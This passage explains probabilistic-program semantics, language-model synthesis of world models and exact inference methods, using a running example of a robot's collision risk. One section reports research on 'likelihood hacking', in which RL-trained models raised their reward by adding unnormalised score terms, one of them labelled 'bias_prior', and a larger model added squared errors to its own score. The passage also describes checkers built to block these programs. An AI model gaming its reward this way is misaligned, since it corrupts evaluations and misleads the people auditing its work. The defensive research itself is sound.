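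An s-finite measure is a countable sum of finite measures, which may overlap. The weight on "done" is s-finite because it is the sum 1 + 1 + 1 and so on. A program with inputs corresponds to a kernel, which gives a measure over results for each input. A finite kernel has a single limit on the total weight that holds for all inputs, and an s-finite kernel is a countable sum of finite kernels. Vákár and Ong credit Sam Staton with showing, in 2017, that s-finite kernels correspond precisely to first-order programs, meaning those that don't treat functions as values. Running one such program after another gives another s-finite kernel, and the order of independent statements does not matter. The measure that counts points on the real line is not s-finite, so no program can reproduce the counterexample. In his later tutorial *Probabilistic Programs as Measures*, Staton recommends s-finite kernels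 as a basis for the first-order parts of languages such as Church.

According to *The Geometry of Bayesian Programming* (2019), a semantics built from these kernels also justifies changing the order of sampling and scoring steps. This can save time, because a sampler can score an observation before making unrelated random draws and abandon runs that fit it poorly. Vákár and Ong derive conditions for other rewrites, including importance sampling, the technique behind Gen's weighted proposals. The proposal must give every result that matters some chance of being drawn. If it never generates a run in which the robot's sensor misses an obstacle, the estimated collision probability is zero however many runs the engineer does.

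Some languages need a different formulation. ProbZelus, an extension of a language for embedded control systems, lets designers write equations in any order. The earlier semantics, based on measures, uses nested integrals, which make sense only if each equation comes after those it depends on. Baudart and colleagues therefore defined a program's result and weight for each fixed setting of its random seeds. They proved that this definition agrees with the earlier semantics, and used it to prove that a program transformation required by one inference algorithm is correct.

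### Distributions over functions

The Church version of the robot takes its policy as an argument, and the policy could itself be random. If the sensor returned a distance, for example, an engineer might want a distribution over functions from distances to speeds. *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (Heunen, Kammar and colleagues, 2017) discusses a program of this kind, which draws the slope and intercept of a straight line, conditions on five noisy points, and returns the line as a function.

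Standard probability theory assigns probabilities only to a chosen family of sets, the measurable ones. An operation is measurable if, for every measurable set of outputs, the inputs that produce those outputs form a measurable set. Otherwise, some sets of outputs have no defined probability. A program that applies a random function f to a random number x performs the operation (f, x) → f(x), which therefore has to be measurable. Robert Aumann proved in 1961 that if f can be any measurable function from real numbers to real numbers, no choice of measurable sets of functions makes this operation measurable.

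Heunen and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from random variables instead of sets. A quasi-Borel space is a set X together with a collection of functions from the real numbers to X. The real number acts as a random seed, and the functions in the collection are the permitted ways of turning a seed into an element of X. The collection has to satisfy three conditions:

- It contains every constant function.
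- If it contains a function, it also contains the version that first applies a measurable function to the seed.
- It allows case splits, in which countably many measurable ranges of the seed each use a different function from the collection.

A probability distribution on X consists of a permitted function from seeds to X and an ordinary distribution over seeds. When X is a space of functions, a map from seeds to functions gives an operation that takes a seed and an argument and returns the function's value. The map is permitted if this operation turns permitted random variables into permitted random variables. Applying a random function to a random argument is then always well defined. In the regression program, the seed determines the slope and intercept, which determine the line.

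For real numbers and countable sets, the new definition gives exactly the usual measurable functions, so the analysis of the first-order robot program is unaffected. But the model also contains maps that no program computes, such as Geoffroy's example of a map that keeps only the continuous part of a distribution. He proposes a refinement that excludes this map and also handles recursion, which Church's `shift` needs, but his paper covers only programs without conditioning. Dahlqvist and Kozen also use linear operators for higher-order programs, but their type system doesn't allow a program to use the same random sample twice. The robot's code does this with `obstacle`, which affects both the sensor's report and the collision test.

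### Events of probability zero

Suppose the robot has two obstacles ahead, at distances X and Y, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 metre. Someone then tells the engineer that the distances are equal. How likely is it that both obstacles are within 10 centimetres?

The event X = Y has probability zero, so Bayes' rule gives 0/0. We can instead condition on near-equality and let the tolerance ε shrink to 0, but the answer depends on how we define near-equality. If X − Y must lie within ε of 0, then the permitted values of y form a band of width 2ε for every x, apart from edge effects that vanish as ε shrinks. The posterior for X is therefore uniform, and the answer is 0.1. If Y/X must lie within ε of 1, the band has width 2εx, so larger values of x get proportionally more weight. The posterior density is then 2x, and the answer is 0.01.

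Both calculations are correct and describe the same event. This is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, and Saad states that there is no canonical way to condition on the bare event that two continuous quantities are equal. The engineer therefore has to specify the measurement. If each sensor records its distance in whole centimetres, rounded down, the two readings match with probability 0.01, and ordinary conditioning on a match gives 0.1. Measuring the ratio of the distances instead would support the smaller figure.

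Programs run into the same problem when different branches observe different things. *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming*, by Jules Jacobs, gives an example where a coin flip decides whether the program observes a person's height or weight. Densities have units, so measuring height in centimetres instead of metres divides its density by 100 and shifts the posterior odds of the two branches by the same factor. Jacobs replaces each exact reading with a small interval and lets the widths shrink to zero. The user chooses how fast each width shrinks, which removes the dependence on units but makes the answer depend on those choices.

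Saad objects that these limits don't form a proper distribution, because the limiting probability of the conditioning event itself is 0 when it should be 1. He also argues that the height-or-weight program doesn't describe an observation, because two different values of a single measured quantity could never occur together. In this program, the event for readings of 2 metres and 90 kilograms overlaps with the event for 1 metre and 90 kilograms, since the coin may have selected the weight in both cases.

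### An explicit posterior across different runs

Saad's remedy changes the language. A program no longer has "observe" statements scattered through its branches. It returns a list of values, and a single final statement fixes what that list was. The following example adapts one of his to a range sensor that may be stuck:

```
stuck = sample bernoulli(0.5)
if stuck == 1
    z = sample bernoulli(0.5)
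else
    z = sample uniform(0, 1)
return [z]; observe [1]
```

A sensor has a 0.5 probability of being stuck. A stuck sensor returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, while a working one returns a number distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. If the reading is exactly 1, languages that multiply by a probability in one branch and a density in the other give the stuck branch a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the working branch a weight of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. They therefore calculate a 1/3 probability that the sensor is stuck. The correct probability is 1, because a working sensor has zero probability of returning exactly 1.

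The new semantics defines conditioning by disintegration. This splits the prior into a family of distributions, one for each possible observation, such that each contains only runs that produce its observation and their average over all observations gives back the prior. For a run x on a path through the program, and an observation z that the run produces, the posterior density is

posterior(path, x | z) = prior(path, x) × r(path, z) / (p(z) × J(path, x))

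Here p(z) is the normalising constant, and J measures how much the returned values stretch or compress the space of runs near x. For the two obstacles, J is constant if the program returns x − y, which gives the uniform posterior. If the program returns y/x, J is proportional to 1/x along the line of equal distances, and dividing by it gives the density 2x. The formula resolves the paradox by requiring the programmer to state which quantity was returned, without ruling out either answer.

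The factor r is 1 for the paths of lowest rank that can produce z and 0 for the others. A path's rank is the number of independent continuous directions in which its returned list can vary. A path of rank m gives a neighbourhood of z of size ε a probability of order ε^m, so paths with a higher rank become negligible as ε shrinks. In the example, the stuck path has rank 0 and the working path has rank 1, so the stuck path gets all the probability. Lists of different lengths count as different observations, so a run that returns one reading is never compared with a run that returns two.

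Densities from different paths are comparable only if they refer to a common base measure, such as length or a count of points. Saad constructs one by counting each observable value only once, at its lowest rank, and proves that it is sigma-finite. Adding up the base measures of all the paths instead fails for loops. Suppose the robot returned a continuous range reading at the end of its shift. The shift can end after any number of rounds, so the sum would count every interval of readings infinitely often. The result is s-finite but not sigma-finite, and a density relative to it would have to compare finite probabilities with infinite weights. Vákár and Ong prove disintegration results for s-finite kernels, but Saad needs sigma-finiteness to get ordinary densities that an inference algorithm can evaluate.

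The theory assumes that programs stop with probability 1 and that the returned values depend smoothly on the continuous choices along each path. Saad knows of no existing language that fully supports it, and finding the rank of an observation may require analysing the whole program. He proves that, for programs that return only values they sampled, likelihood weighting converges to the right posterior if it keeps only the runs of lowest rank seen so far, but convergence can be slow. If the prior probability of a stuck sensor were one in a million, the first several hundred thousand runs might well contain no stuck sensor, and the estimate would be 0 when the correct answer is 1.

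Disintegration also leaves the posterior undetermined on any set of observations with probability zero, and any single reading of a continuous quantity is such a set. Saad accepts this because the family of posteriors as a whole is correct for almost all data drawn from the model. But someone making a safety claim usually has one particular log. Treating each recorded number as the small interval of values that the instrument rounds to that number gives the observation a positive probability and the posterior a definite value, though the posterior is then harder to calculate.

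### A defined number may still be unknown

A semantics defines the collision probability even when nobody can compute it. For example, the conditional distributions that Ackerman and colleagues proved uncomputable are well defined.

Vákár and Ong describe the same division of labour for statistical models. The program denotes a measure whose total may not be 1, and an inference algorithm is a procedure for normalising it, often only approximately. If two algorithms give different answers about the robot, at least one is wrong, but the semantics doesn't identify which. Proving that a method for computing bounds, such as one based on intervals, is sound requires showing that, for every program it accepts, the probability defined by the original semantics lies on the stated side of the bound.

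## Having a language model write the program

The robot program contains four probabilities and one loop, so an engineer can write it by hand and a colleague can check every line. A world model of a hospital or a power grid would need far more variables, and nobody could list them all in advance. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit in cognitive science, where hand-written probabilistic models predict human judgements well but cannot handle considerations their designers left out. Language models can write probabilistic programs from an English description, and Dalrymple and colleagues' grading of world models allows this if people audit the result.

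Usually, a language model or a search algorithm proposes candidate programs based on text or data. Software scores the candidates and keeps the best one, which a person can then audit. The scoring method deserves as much attention as the language model, because it determines which mistakes remain in the program that the person audits.

### From a description to a program

The approach goes back to *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), by Wong, Grand and colleagues, in which a language model translates sentences into probabilistic programs. According to *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), these programs can also call physics simulators and planners. The 2023 work assumed that the text stated all the relevant structure. The Model Synthesis Architecture, which Wong and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to supply what the text leaves out.

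The language model, Llama-3.1-70B, first translates each observation and question into code, using functions that are not yet defined, such as `beat` or `intrinsic_strength`. It then writes eight versions of the missing background knowledge in English, each with a list of which variables depend on which. The same model, with a different prompt, scores the versions, and the highest-scoring one becomes the basis for a full program in the probabilistic language WebPPL. The system accepts the program if it compiles and returns answers, without comparing it with data at this stage.

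Wong and colleagues tested the system on short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Each story reported some match results and came with eight questions about the athletes and their future matches. In the first experiment, 78 people read stories that explained how strength and effort (or shooting accuracy) produce a result. In the second, 80 people read versions that only named these factors. For the third, 20 people invented new details, such as a pulled shoulder muscle, and 20 others judged nine stories that included them. The synthesised programs generally matched people's average answers about as well as one half of the participants matched the other. They also matched people better than Llama's own answers did, with or without written reasoning, except in the biathlon, where the two did about equally well. The programs' advantage was largest in the third experiment.

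This is evidence that the programs' inferences resemble people's, which doesn't make them accurate. The published examples also suggest what an auditor would have to check. In one program, an athlete pulls a shoulder muscle with probability 0.05 in any match, and the injury multiplies the athlete's strength by 0.7. The language model supplied both numbers without any data. Other programs left out an average that the English description called for. The system often failed to make an injury affect only later matches until the researchers gave it a library of functions for reasoning about time. Even then, the published program calls a function named `any_previous_time_inclusive`, which suggests that an injury also weakens the athlete in the match where it happens. If so, the code contradicts the English comment directly above it, an error that a compiler can't detect.

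Searching for one large program becomes harder as the environment grows. *PoE-World* (2025) reports that WorldCoder, an earlier system that writes a single Python program for the whole environment, struggles beyond simple grid worlds. PoE-World combines many small programs in a product of experts, which multiplies their probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1. It can learn models of complex Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, from a brief demonstration, and these models are accurate enough for planning. Small programs are easier to read, but the combined probability may not be close to any of theirs. If one program gives an obstacle a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.3, the product gives it 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.63), or about 0.045.

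### Scoring programs by marginal likelihood

When data are available, an obvious score for a candidate program is the marginal likelihood, the probability or density that the program assigns to the data. *Stochastic Summaries* (2026) describes a search that uses this score. The search starts from a sketch with at least one recursive function and fills in the body of each function. It also lowers a candidate's score in proportion to the probability that the candidate never halts. For example, a function that calls itself twice with probability 0.6 and otherwise stops will run forever with probability 1/3. The penalty makes such programs less likely to be selected but does not exclude them.

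The marginal likelihood is a sensible score because a proper model has a fixed budget. Its probabilities over all possible data sets add up to 1, so it can assign more to one data set only by assigning less to others. Let h be the true distribution of the data and q the program's. On fresh data,

average of log q(y) = average of log h(y) − KL(h, q)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The term before it does not depend on the program. The program with the highest average score is therefore the one closest to the true distribution, as long as every candidate stays within the budget.

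### Likelihood hacking

Common probabilistic languages do not ensure that a program's normalising constants sum to 1 over all possible data, or integrate to 1 if the data are continuous. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, by Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, defines likelihood hacking as the case in which this total is not 1.

Suppose the robot is exactly 2 metres from a wall and its range sensor has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. A program that models one reading y, in metres, might contain the same line twice:

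```
observe y from normal(2, 0.01)
observe y from normal(2, 0.01)
```

With one of these lines, the program assigns y an ordinary Gaussian density, which integrates to 1. With both, it assigns the square of that density, which integrates to 1 / (2 × 0.01 × √π), or about 28. A reading of exactly 2 metres then has a log score of 7.4 instead of 3.7, although the program's predictions are no better. If y were in centimetres, the integral would be about 0.28 and the second line would lower the score. Neither two-line program describes a probability distribution over readings, so the definition covers both.

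The repeated line also affects what the program infers, because the program treats one reading as two independent ones. If the distance to the wall is unknown and the prior is broad, the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.7 centimetres instead of 1. A safety claim based on this distance would assume more precision than the sensor has.

### What happened in training

Karwowski and colleagues tested whether a language model would produce such programs by training Qwen3-4B, a small model, with reinforcement learning to write programs in the Python library PyMC. Each prompt involved three binary values from a coin with a random bias, and the reward was the estimated log marginal likelihood of those values. At each step, they requested 800 programs, 160 for each of five prompts, and the training method made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The instructions listed `pm.Potential`, PyMC's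 version of the "score" instruction, among the permitted tools.

Three binary values allow only eight data sets, so the researchers could estimate a program's probability for each one and add them up. They did this every five steps for five to ten programs. At step 5 of each run, they checked eight programs and found one that failed to normalise, meaning its probabilities did not sum to 1.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
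|---|---|---|
| Training steps completed | 29 | 28 |
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs using `pm.Potential` | 804 | 606 |
| Programs with a log score above 0 | 64 | 42 |
| Highest share of non-normalised programs in one check | 12.5% | 20.0% |

A probability cannot exceed 1, so a program that assigns valid probabilities to coin flips cannot have a log score above 0, apart from estimation error. Every program that scored above 3 had added a term directly to its score. One added a constant of about 9.2, which multiplies the weight of every data set by about 10,000. Another added −10 log(p + 0.000001), where p is the coin's bias, and labelled the term "bias_prior". The label could mislead an auditor, but it does not show that the model meant to deceive, because ordinary PyMC code uses similar names for legitimate terms.

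Double observation contributed little here, because a coin flip has a probability of at most 1, so observing it twice from the same coin cannot raise the score. One high-scoring program observed its data twice, but the researchers found that the repetition was harmless and an added term produced the gain.

It is unclear how much of this behaviour came from training. The researchers' catalogue includes a hacked program from step 0, presumably before any training had taken effect. Seven untrained models also produced exploits in 0.79% of 1,400 programs, or about six per 800-program batch. Training probably made exploits more common, since 4.6% and 3.6% of valid programs in the two runs used `pm.Potential`, but Qwen3-4B was not among the seven untrained models. Programs scoring above 0 remained rare, at about 0.3% of the total. Even so, a single exploit in a batch is enough to spoil the result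 if the system keeps only its highest-scoring program.

A larger model showed similar behaviour in linear regression. It wrote a Stan program that added its squared prediction errors to its own score, so worse predictions led to a higher reward.

### A language that keeps the total at 1

Karwowski and colleagues define a small language in which likelihood hacking is impossible. It has three restrictions:

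- A program must use each data point exactly once, as the value in an "observe" instruction. After that the data point becomes an ordinary value, which the program may reuse freely.
- There is no "score" instruction.
- A program may observe data only from normalised distributions. It cannot add two densities, which would integrate to 2, but it can mix them with weights that add up to 1.

The first restriction also prevents a program from using the data it is supposed to predict. If a program could set a coin's bias equal to the observed result and then observe that result, it would assign probability 1 to every data set. With three flips, the probabilities of the eight possible data sets would add up to 8 instead of 1.

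The proof that these restrictions suffice works through a program piece by piece. For two data points, the total is

∫ q(y₁) [ ∫ q(y₂ | y₁) dy₂ ] dy₁

The distribution of the second data point may depend on the first, but it is normalised for every value of the first, so the inner integral is always 1. This leaves the integral of q(y₁), which is also 1. If the program draws an unknown value between the two data points, its total is an average of totals that each equal 1, so it is still 1. This step changes the order of integration, which the theory of s-finite kernels justifies. If the program branches, both branches have to use the same data points, and the choice between them cannot depend on data that the program has not yet observed. Under these conditions, the total is a weighted average of the two branches' totals, which are both 1, so it is also 1.

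The guarantee covers every program in the language, and a compiler can check the restrictions without running the program. But the language has no recursion, so the theorem does not apply to a model with the robot's unbounded loop. With recursion, non-termination could also bring the total probability below 1.

### Checking real programs

The researchers built two tools from these rules. SafePyMC inspects a PyMC model before inference and rejects added score terms, custom densities, and models not properly connected to the supplied data. It rejected all 20 exploits in a selected test set and accepted one legitimate program. It cannot catch every exploit, because Python code can alter a model while it is running. SafeStan checks programs in a restricted version of Stan, whose simpler syntax allows stronger guarantees.

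A lightweight version of SafeStan also checked 4,800 programs during 12 steps of training. It penalised eight, five of them only because a comment mentioned `pm.Potential`. In a later audit, none of 218 sampled programs from runs with this check failed to normalise, compared with 11 of 961 from runs without any check. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if the check had no effect and the samples were independent, 0 out of 218 would still occur about 8% of the time.

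The restrictions exclude some legitimate models. To measure how many existing models are compatible, the researchers collected 1,163 Stan models from the web and had a language model try to translate each into SafeStan. It left 315 unchanged and made small mechanical changes to 406, for a total of 721 compatible models, or 62%. Another 164 used improper priors, which have infinite total weight and therefore give no valid marginal likelihood, and 40 more needed a built-in way to mix distributions. Replacing the improper priors with wide proper ones and adding a mixture operation would raise the projected total to 925, or 79.5%.

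The figure of 721 is fairly reliable, because the researchers ran the original and translated models and compared the results, but the other 204 are a projection. The language model also classified models as needing major changes, and a better translator might have found acceptable versions of some of them. Compatibility ranged from 88% for one author's case studies to 49% for a collection that researchers use to test inference algorithms.

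### Normalised but wrong

Most of the evidence on likelihood hacking comes from data sets of three coin flips, and the exploits in the test set all work by adding score terms. Larger models and richer data may produce exploits that the tools do not catch. In most realistic cases the marginal likelihood also has to be estimated, so a normalised program could still gain by causing the inference algorithm to overestimate it. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that approximate inference allows new exploits, which their theorem does not address.

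A program can pass a perfect check and still describe the world incorrectly. Suppose the robot's sensor really misses 10% of obstacles. The collision probability is then about 0.048, almost twice the permitted 0.025. A program that uses the original figure of 5% is properly normalised and gives 0.0245, so a verifier could correctly prove that the program meets the limit. The error might not show up in the data either. In a log of 20 obstacles, 5% has a higher likelihood than 10% whenever the sensor missed at most one, which happens about 39% of the time.

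## Computing the probability exactly

The most direct way to check a safety claim about the robot is to compute the failure probability exactly from the program that models its world. One equation was enough for the robot's shift, but larger programs need software. Each exact method works only for programs with a particular kind of structure.

### Counting weighted models

Dice is a language for programs with finitely many outcomes, which Holtzen, Van den Broeck and Millstein (2020), in *Scaling Exact Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs*, introduced. It has coin flips, functions that don't call themselves, loops with a fixed limit, and observations anywhere in the program. The following program asks how likely an obstacle is when the robot's sensor reports nothing:

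```
let obstacle = flip 0.1 in
let report = if obstacle then flip 0.95 else flip 0.02 in
let silent = observe !report in
obstacle
```

Dice replaces each flip with a true-or-false variable, here f1 for the obstacle, f2 for its detection and f3 for a false alarm. It then translates the program into two logical formulas. The first, f1, describes the runs that return true. The second, (f1 and not f2) or (not f1 and not f3), describes the runs that satisfy the observation. Dice stores the probabilities separately, as weights. For example, f1 has weight 0.1 when true and 0.9 when false.

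Logicians call an assignment of values that satisfies a formula a model of it, a use of the word that has nothing to do with world models. The weight of an assignment is the product of the weights of its values, and the weighted model count of a formula is the total weight of its models. Four of the eight possible assignments satisfy the observation:

| Obstacle (f1) | Detection (f2) | False alarm (f3) | Weight |
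|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001 |
| true | false | false | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.0049 |
| false | true | false | 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.8379 |
| false | false | false | 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.0441 |

The total is 0.887, and the two assignments with an obstacle contribute 0.005 of it. The posterior probability of an obstacle is therefore 0.005/0.887, or about 0.0056, the same as Bayes' rule gave.

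Listing every assignment takes too long for larger programs, so Dice turns each formula into a binary decision diagram. This is a flowchart that tests one variable at a time and ends in true or false, with identical parts merged. The diagram for the observation tests f1 first, then f2 if there is an obstacle and f3 if there isn't. Dice works upwards from the bottom and gives each test the weighted average of its two branches:

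```
f2:  0.95 × 0    + 0.05 × 1    = 0.05
f3:  0.02 × 0    + 0.98 × 1    = 0.98
f1:  0.1  × 0.05 + 0.9  × 0.98 = 0.887
```

For runs that also contain an obstacle, the f3 branch counts as 0 and the result is 0.005. Counting takes one pass through the diagram, so the time grows in proportion to the diagram's size. The weights are applied after the diagram is built, so the engineer can change the sensor's miss rate and recount without rebuilding it.

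### What keeps a diagram small

Holtzen and colleagues show the benefit of merging using a chain of coin flips in which each result determines the bias of the next coin. In a chain of 20 flips, 2^19 (524,288) paths lead to a final result of true, but the diagram needs only 39 tests. Once a flip's result is known, earlier results don't affect later flips, so all the paths that reach that result can share the rest of the diagram.

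The robot's shift has the same structure. Dice cannot run the original loop, but it can run the version capped at 34 rounds. Each round adds three tests to the diagram: whether there is an obstacle, whether the sensor detects it, and whether the shift ends. The diagram omits the false-alarm variable because both of its branches lead to the same node. It therefore has only 102 tests, and counting it gives the upper bound of 0.0249.

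Dice also saves computation by reusing a function's diagram each time the program calls that function. In one of the paper's examples, a server in a computer network sends each packet along one of two routes with equal probability, and one route drops a packet with probability 0.0001. A packet gets through with probability 0.99995, or about 0.99985 if it crosses three such networks in a row. Dice builds the diagram for one network and reuses it for the other two. Holtzen and colleagues report that this reuse can speed up inference by orders of magnitude, and that Dice handled a real program with 1.9 megabytes of source code. They also report exact inference on programs with hundreds of thousands of random variables.

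A diagram can still grow exponentially if early choices affect much later ones. Suppose a program draws whether each of a map's 20 cells contains an obstacle, and then whether the sensor fails in each cell. A collision occurs if any cell has both. If the diagram tests the variables in that order, it needs a separate branch for every arrangement of obstacles, and about 2.1 million tests in total. If the program instead draws each cell's sensor failure right after its obstacle, 40 tests are enough. An engineer can sometimes fix a slow model by moving a few lines, but some diagrams grow exponentially in any order, such as the one for the middle digit of the product of two random integers.

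Counting is also hard in general (the worst case for Dice is at least as hard as the #P problems), so good results on some programs are weak evidence about others. In *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting*, Bryant (2025) ran D4, a compiler that produces a related kind of diagram, on 200 formulas from a 2024 competition. D4 finished 100 of them within an hour each, on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory. Competition formulas are meant to be difficult, but an engineer can't easily tell in advance whether D4 would finish on a given world model.

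### Integrals and sum-product expressions

Dice does not support a distance that varies continuously. *Weighted Automata for Exact Inference in Discrete Probabilistic Programs* (Geißler and Winkler, 2025) mentions two exact approaches that do. PSI manipulates formulas for probability densities, and SPPL uses sum-product expressions.

PSI does inference with symbolic algebra, so the answer in the following example is a fraction with no rounding. Suppose an obstacle's distance x is uniform between 0 and 1 metre, and the sensor misses it with probability x/10. The probability of a miss is the integral of x/10 from 0 to 1, which is 1/20. After a miss, the density of x is (x/10) / (1/20) = 2x, and integrating this from 0.5 to 1 gives a probability of 3/4 that the obstacle was more than half a metre away.

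The method cannot always produce a closed-form answer. If the distance is Gaussian and the miss rate rises along an S-shaped logistic curve, the probability of a miss is the integral of a Gaussian density multiplied by a logistic function, which has no known closed form. PSI leaves such an integral in its answer. The formula is still correct, but comparing it with 0.025 requires numerical integration, which gives a sound bound only if its error has a proven limit. Long programs are also hard to handle, even when every integral has a closed form, because each branch and each comparison between variables can split the formula into more cases.

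SPPL avoids unsolved integrals by restricting which programs people can write. Loops need a fixed limit. A program may transform a continuous variable, for example by squaring it, but may not combine two continuous variables in one expression. The parameters of a distribution may depend on other variables only through a finite number of cases. These rules let SPPL build every program's distribution from one-variable distributions using two operations: a weighted mixture of alternatives (the "sum") and a combination of independent parts (the "product").

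Conditioning preserves this form. If the engineer learns that a distance is less than half a metre, SPPL removes the part of that variable's distribution above 0.5 and adjusts the mixture weights. It can then answer any permitted question using only sums and products of one-variable probabilities. This method rules out some simple questions, such as whether two random distances add up to less than 1 metre. PSI can answer that question by integrating over a triangle.

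SPPL also rejects the logistic miss rate, because the rate takes infinitely many values as the distance varies. The engineer could divide the distances into intervals and give each interval the miss rate at its far end, with a rate of 1 beyond the last interval. Because the miss rate rises with distance, this overstates it throughout, and the exact collision probability of the simplified program is an upper bound on that of the original.

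### Distributions as power series

The number of rounds in the robot's shift has no upper limit, so a finite diagram cannot represent its distribution. A generating function can. It is a power series in which the coefficient of z^n is the probability of the number n. The shift ends in any given round with probability 0.204 and continues with probability 0.796, so the number of rounds has the series

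G(z) = 0.204z + (0.204 × 0.796)z² + (0.204 × 0.796²)z³ + … = 0.204z / (1 − 0.796z)

The fraction on the right encodes infinitely many probabilities. Setting z to 1 adds them up and gives 1. The slope of G at z = 1 is the mean, because differentiating multiplies each probability by its exponent. The mean is therefore 0.204 / (1 − 0.796)² = 1 / 0.204, or about 4.9 rounds.

Program instructions become operations on the series. Adding 2 to a variable multiplies its series by z². Adding two independent variables multiplies their series, so the total number of rounds in two shifts has the series G(z)². A random branch produces a weighted average of the series from its two sides.

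Conditioning keeps the terms that agree with the observation and divides by their sum at z = 1. Suppose the engineer learns that a shift lasted at least three rounds. Removing the first two terms of G(z) leaves 0.796² z² G(z), which equals 0.796², or about 0.634, at z = 1. Dividing by this value gives z² G(z), which has a mean of 6.9. The shift is expected to last another 4.9 rounds after the second, the same as a new shift, because each round has the same chance of being the last.

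Software can find the nth coefficient by differentiating the series n times, setting z to 0 and dividing by n factorial. Genfer, a tool presented in *Exact Bayesian Inference on Discrete Models via Probability Generating Functions* (Zaiser, 2023), does this with automatic differentiation, which avoids the computer algebra that slows down symbolic methods. Genfer accepts continuous unknowns as long as the observations are discrete, so an engineer could infer an unknown rate of obstacles from the number encountered each day. The paper reports that Genfer is often faster than PSI, Dice and Prodigy (an earlier tool based on generating functions), and competitive with sampling on problems that none of the three can solve. Large observed counts are a natural weak point, since observing a count of 1,000 requires a Taylor polynomial of degree 1,000 or more.

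Geißler and Winkler represent the same series as weighted automata, which are networks of states connected by weighted transitions. Some transitions carry a symbol such as z, and the probability of n is the total weight of all paths with exactly n of these symbols. For the robot's rounds, one state is enough to represent the ongoing shift. It has a transition back to itself with weight 0.796 and an exit with weight 0.204, and each carries a z. Instructions become standard constructions on automata. To condition on an event, the method combines the automaton with a second one that accepts only the permitted values. It can compute the normalising constant exactly in time polynomial in the size of the result.

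In one example, an insurer's customers are high-risk with probability 0.1. Low-risk customers file one claim on average and high-risk customers file two, with no upper limit for either group. A customer who has filed at least two claims is high-risk with probability exactly 2/11.

Although the automata contain cycles, the method does not allow loops in the programs. It can therefore use a given distribution over the number of rounds but cannot derive that distribution from the robot's code. The automata can grow exponentially with program length, and Geißler and Winkler have not yet implemented the method.

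### Loops and expected visits

The series for the robot's rounds came from solving the loop by hand. Software can do some of this work by computing the loop's occupation measure, which is the expected number of times the program reaches each state at the start of the loop. Haase, Batz and colleagues revived this idea from a 1984 paper and automated it in *Generating Functions Meet Occupation Measures* (2026).

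For the robot, let V(z) be the series in which the coefficient of z^n is the expected number of times that the robot starts a round having already completed n. The first start contributes 1. Every later one follows an earlier one with probability 0.796 and raises the count by 1, so

V(z) = 1 + 0.796z V(z), and hence V(z) = 1 / (1 − 0.796z)

A started round ends in a collision with probability 0.005, so the series for shifts that end in a collision is 0.005z V(z). At z = 1 this equals 0.005 / 0.204, which gives a collision probability of 0.0245.

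A solution to such an equation is called an invariant, because one more round of the loop leaves it unchanged. Checking a proposed invariant takes one pass through the body of the loop, which is much easier than finding one. Haase and colleagues' tool tries fractions with unknown coefficients, starting with simple ones. For the robot, it could try a / (1 − bz). Substituting this into the equation and clearing the denominator gives a = 1 − bz + 0.796az, so a = 1 and b = 0.796.

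Two more checks show that the result is exact. The expected number of visits must be finite, and the total probability of the final states must equal that of the initial states. On average, the robot starts 4.9 rounds and reaches one final state, for a total of 5.9 visits. The probabilities of "collision" and "safe" add up to 1. The finite expected number of visits also proves that the program stops with probability 1.

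A guess that is too high still gives an upper bound. If the engineer ignores the round count and guesses 5 expected starts, the right-hand side of the equation becomes 1 + 0.796 × 5 = 4.98. This doesn't exceed the guess, so 5 is a valid upper bound on the expected starts. The collision probability is then at most 0.005 × 5 = 0.025, which proves the safety claim.

Haase and colleagues tested the tool on 12 small loops. It found an invariant automatically for seven, needed a template from the user for three, and failed on two. Nine of the ten successes took less than 0.6 seconds and the other took 6.7, not counting time to read the program. In one failure, the expected number of visits was infinite, which no ordinary fraction can represent. In the other, the tool could not establish that every coefficient in the power series of 2C / (C² − 3C + 2) + 1 was non-negative, as an expected number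 of visits must be. The coefficients are 1, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, but the tool's test rejects denominators of this form. No general algorithm for this check is known. Such a limit can make the tool miss a valid invariant but not accept a false one.

The method does not yet cover conditioning, which can shorten a loop, as it did for shifts in which the robot's sensor stayed silent. Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, discuss a puzzle in which someone throws a fair die until it shows 6, and every throw turns out to be even. The average number of throws is 1.5, though most people answer 3, as if the die had only the faces 2, 4 and 6. Each throw continues the game with probability 1/3, ends it with probability 1/6 and otherwise violates the observation. The series is therefore (z/6) / (1 − z/3). Its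 total is 1/4, and dividing the series by that total gives a distribution with mean 1.5.

An earlier method based on generating functions can handle such loops if the user supplies a template for the invariant. Zaiser and colleagues object that finding the template's shape is the hard part, since it already requires a good understanding of the distribution. Their objection seems right for a large world model, particularly one that a language model wrote and nobody has studied closely.

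### Rounding errors

An exact method can still return an inexact number, because computers usually store probabilities as floating-point numbers with about 16 significant digits and a limited range. Bryant evaluated 1,000 combinations of compiled formulas and random positive weights in double precision. In 419 cases a value became too large to store, and in 209 a value became small enough to round to zero. With the weights the competition supplied, 45 of 100 evaluations failed, 40 of them by rounding to zero.

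When all the weights are probabilities, values can become too small to represent, but not too large. The probability of any given sequence of 1,100 fair coin flips is below the smallest positive number that double precision can represent. If a program conditions on such a sequence, its normalising constant becomes zero and the posterior becomes 0/0. A rare accident could likewise appear to have probability zero. Bryant avoids this by storing the exponent in a separate 64-bit number, which took 7% longer than ordinary double precision and worked in all 1,000 cases.

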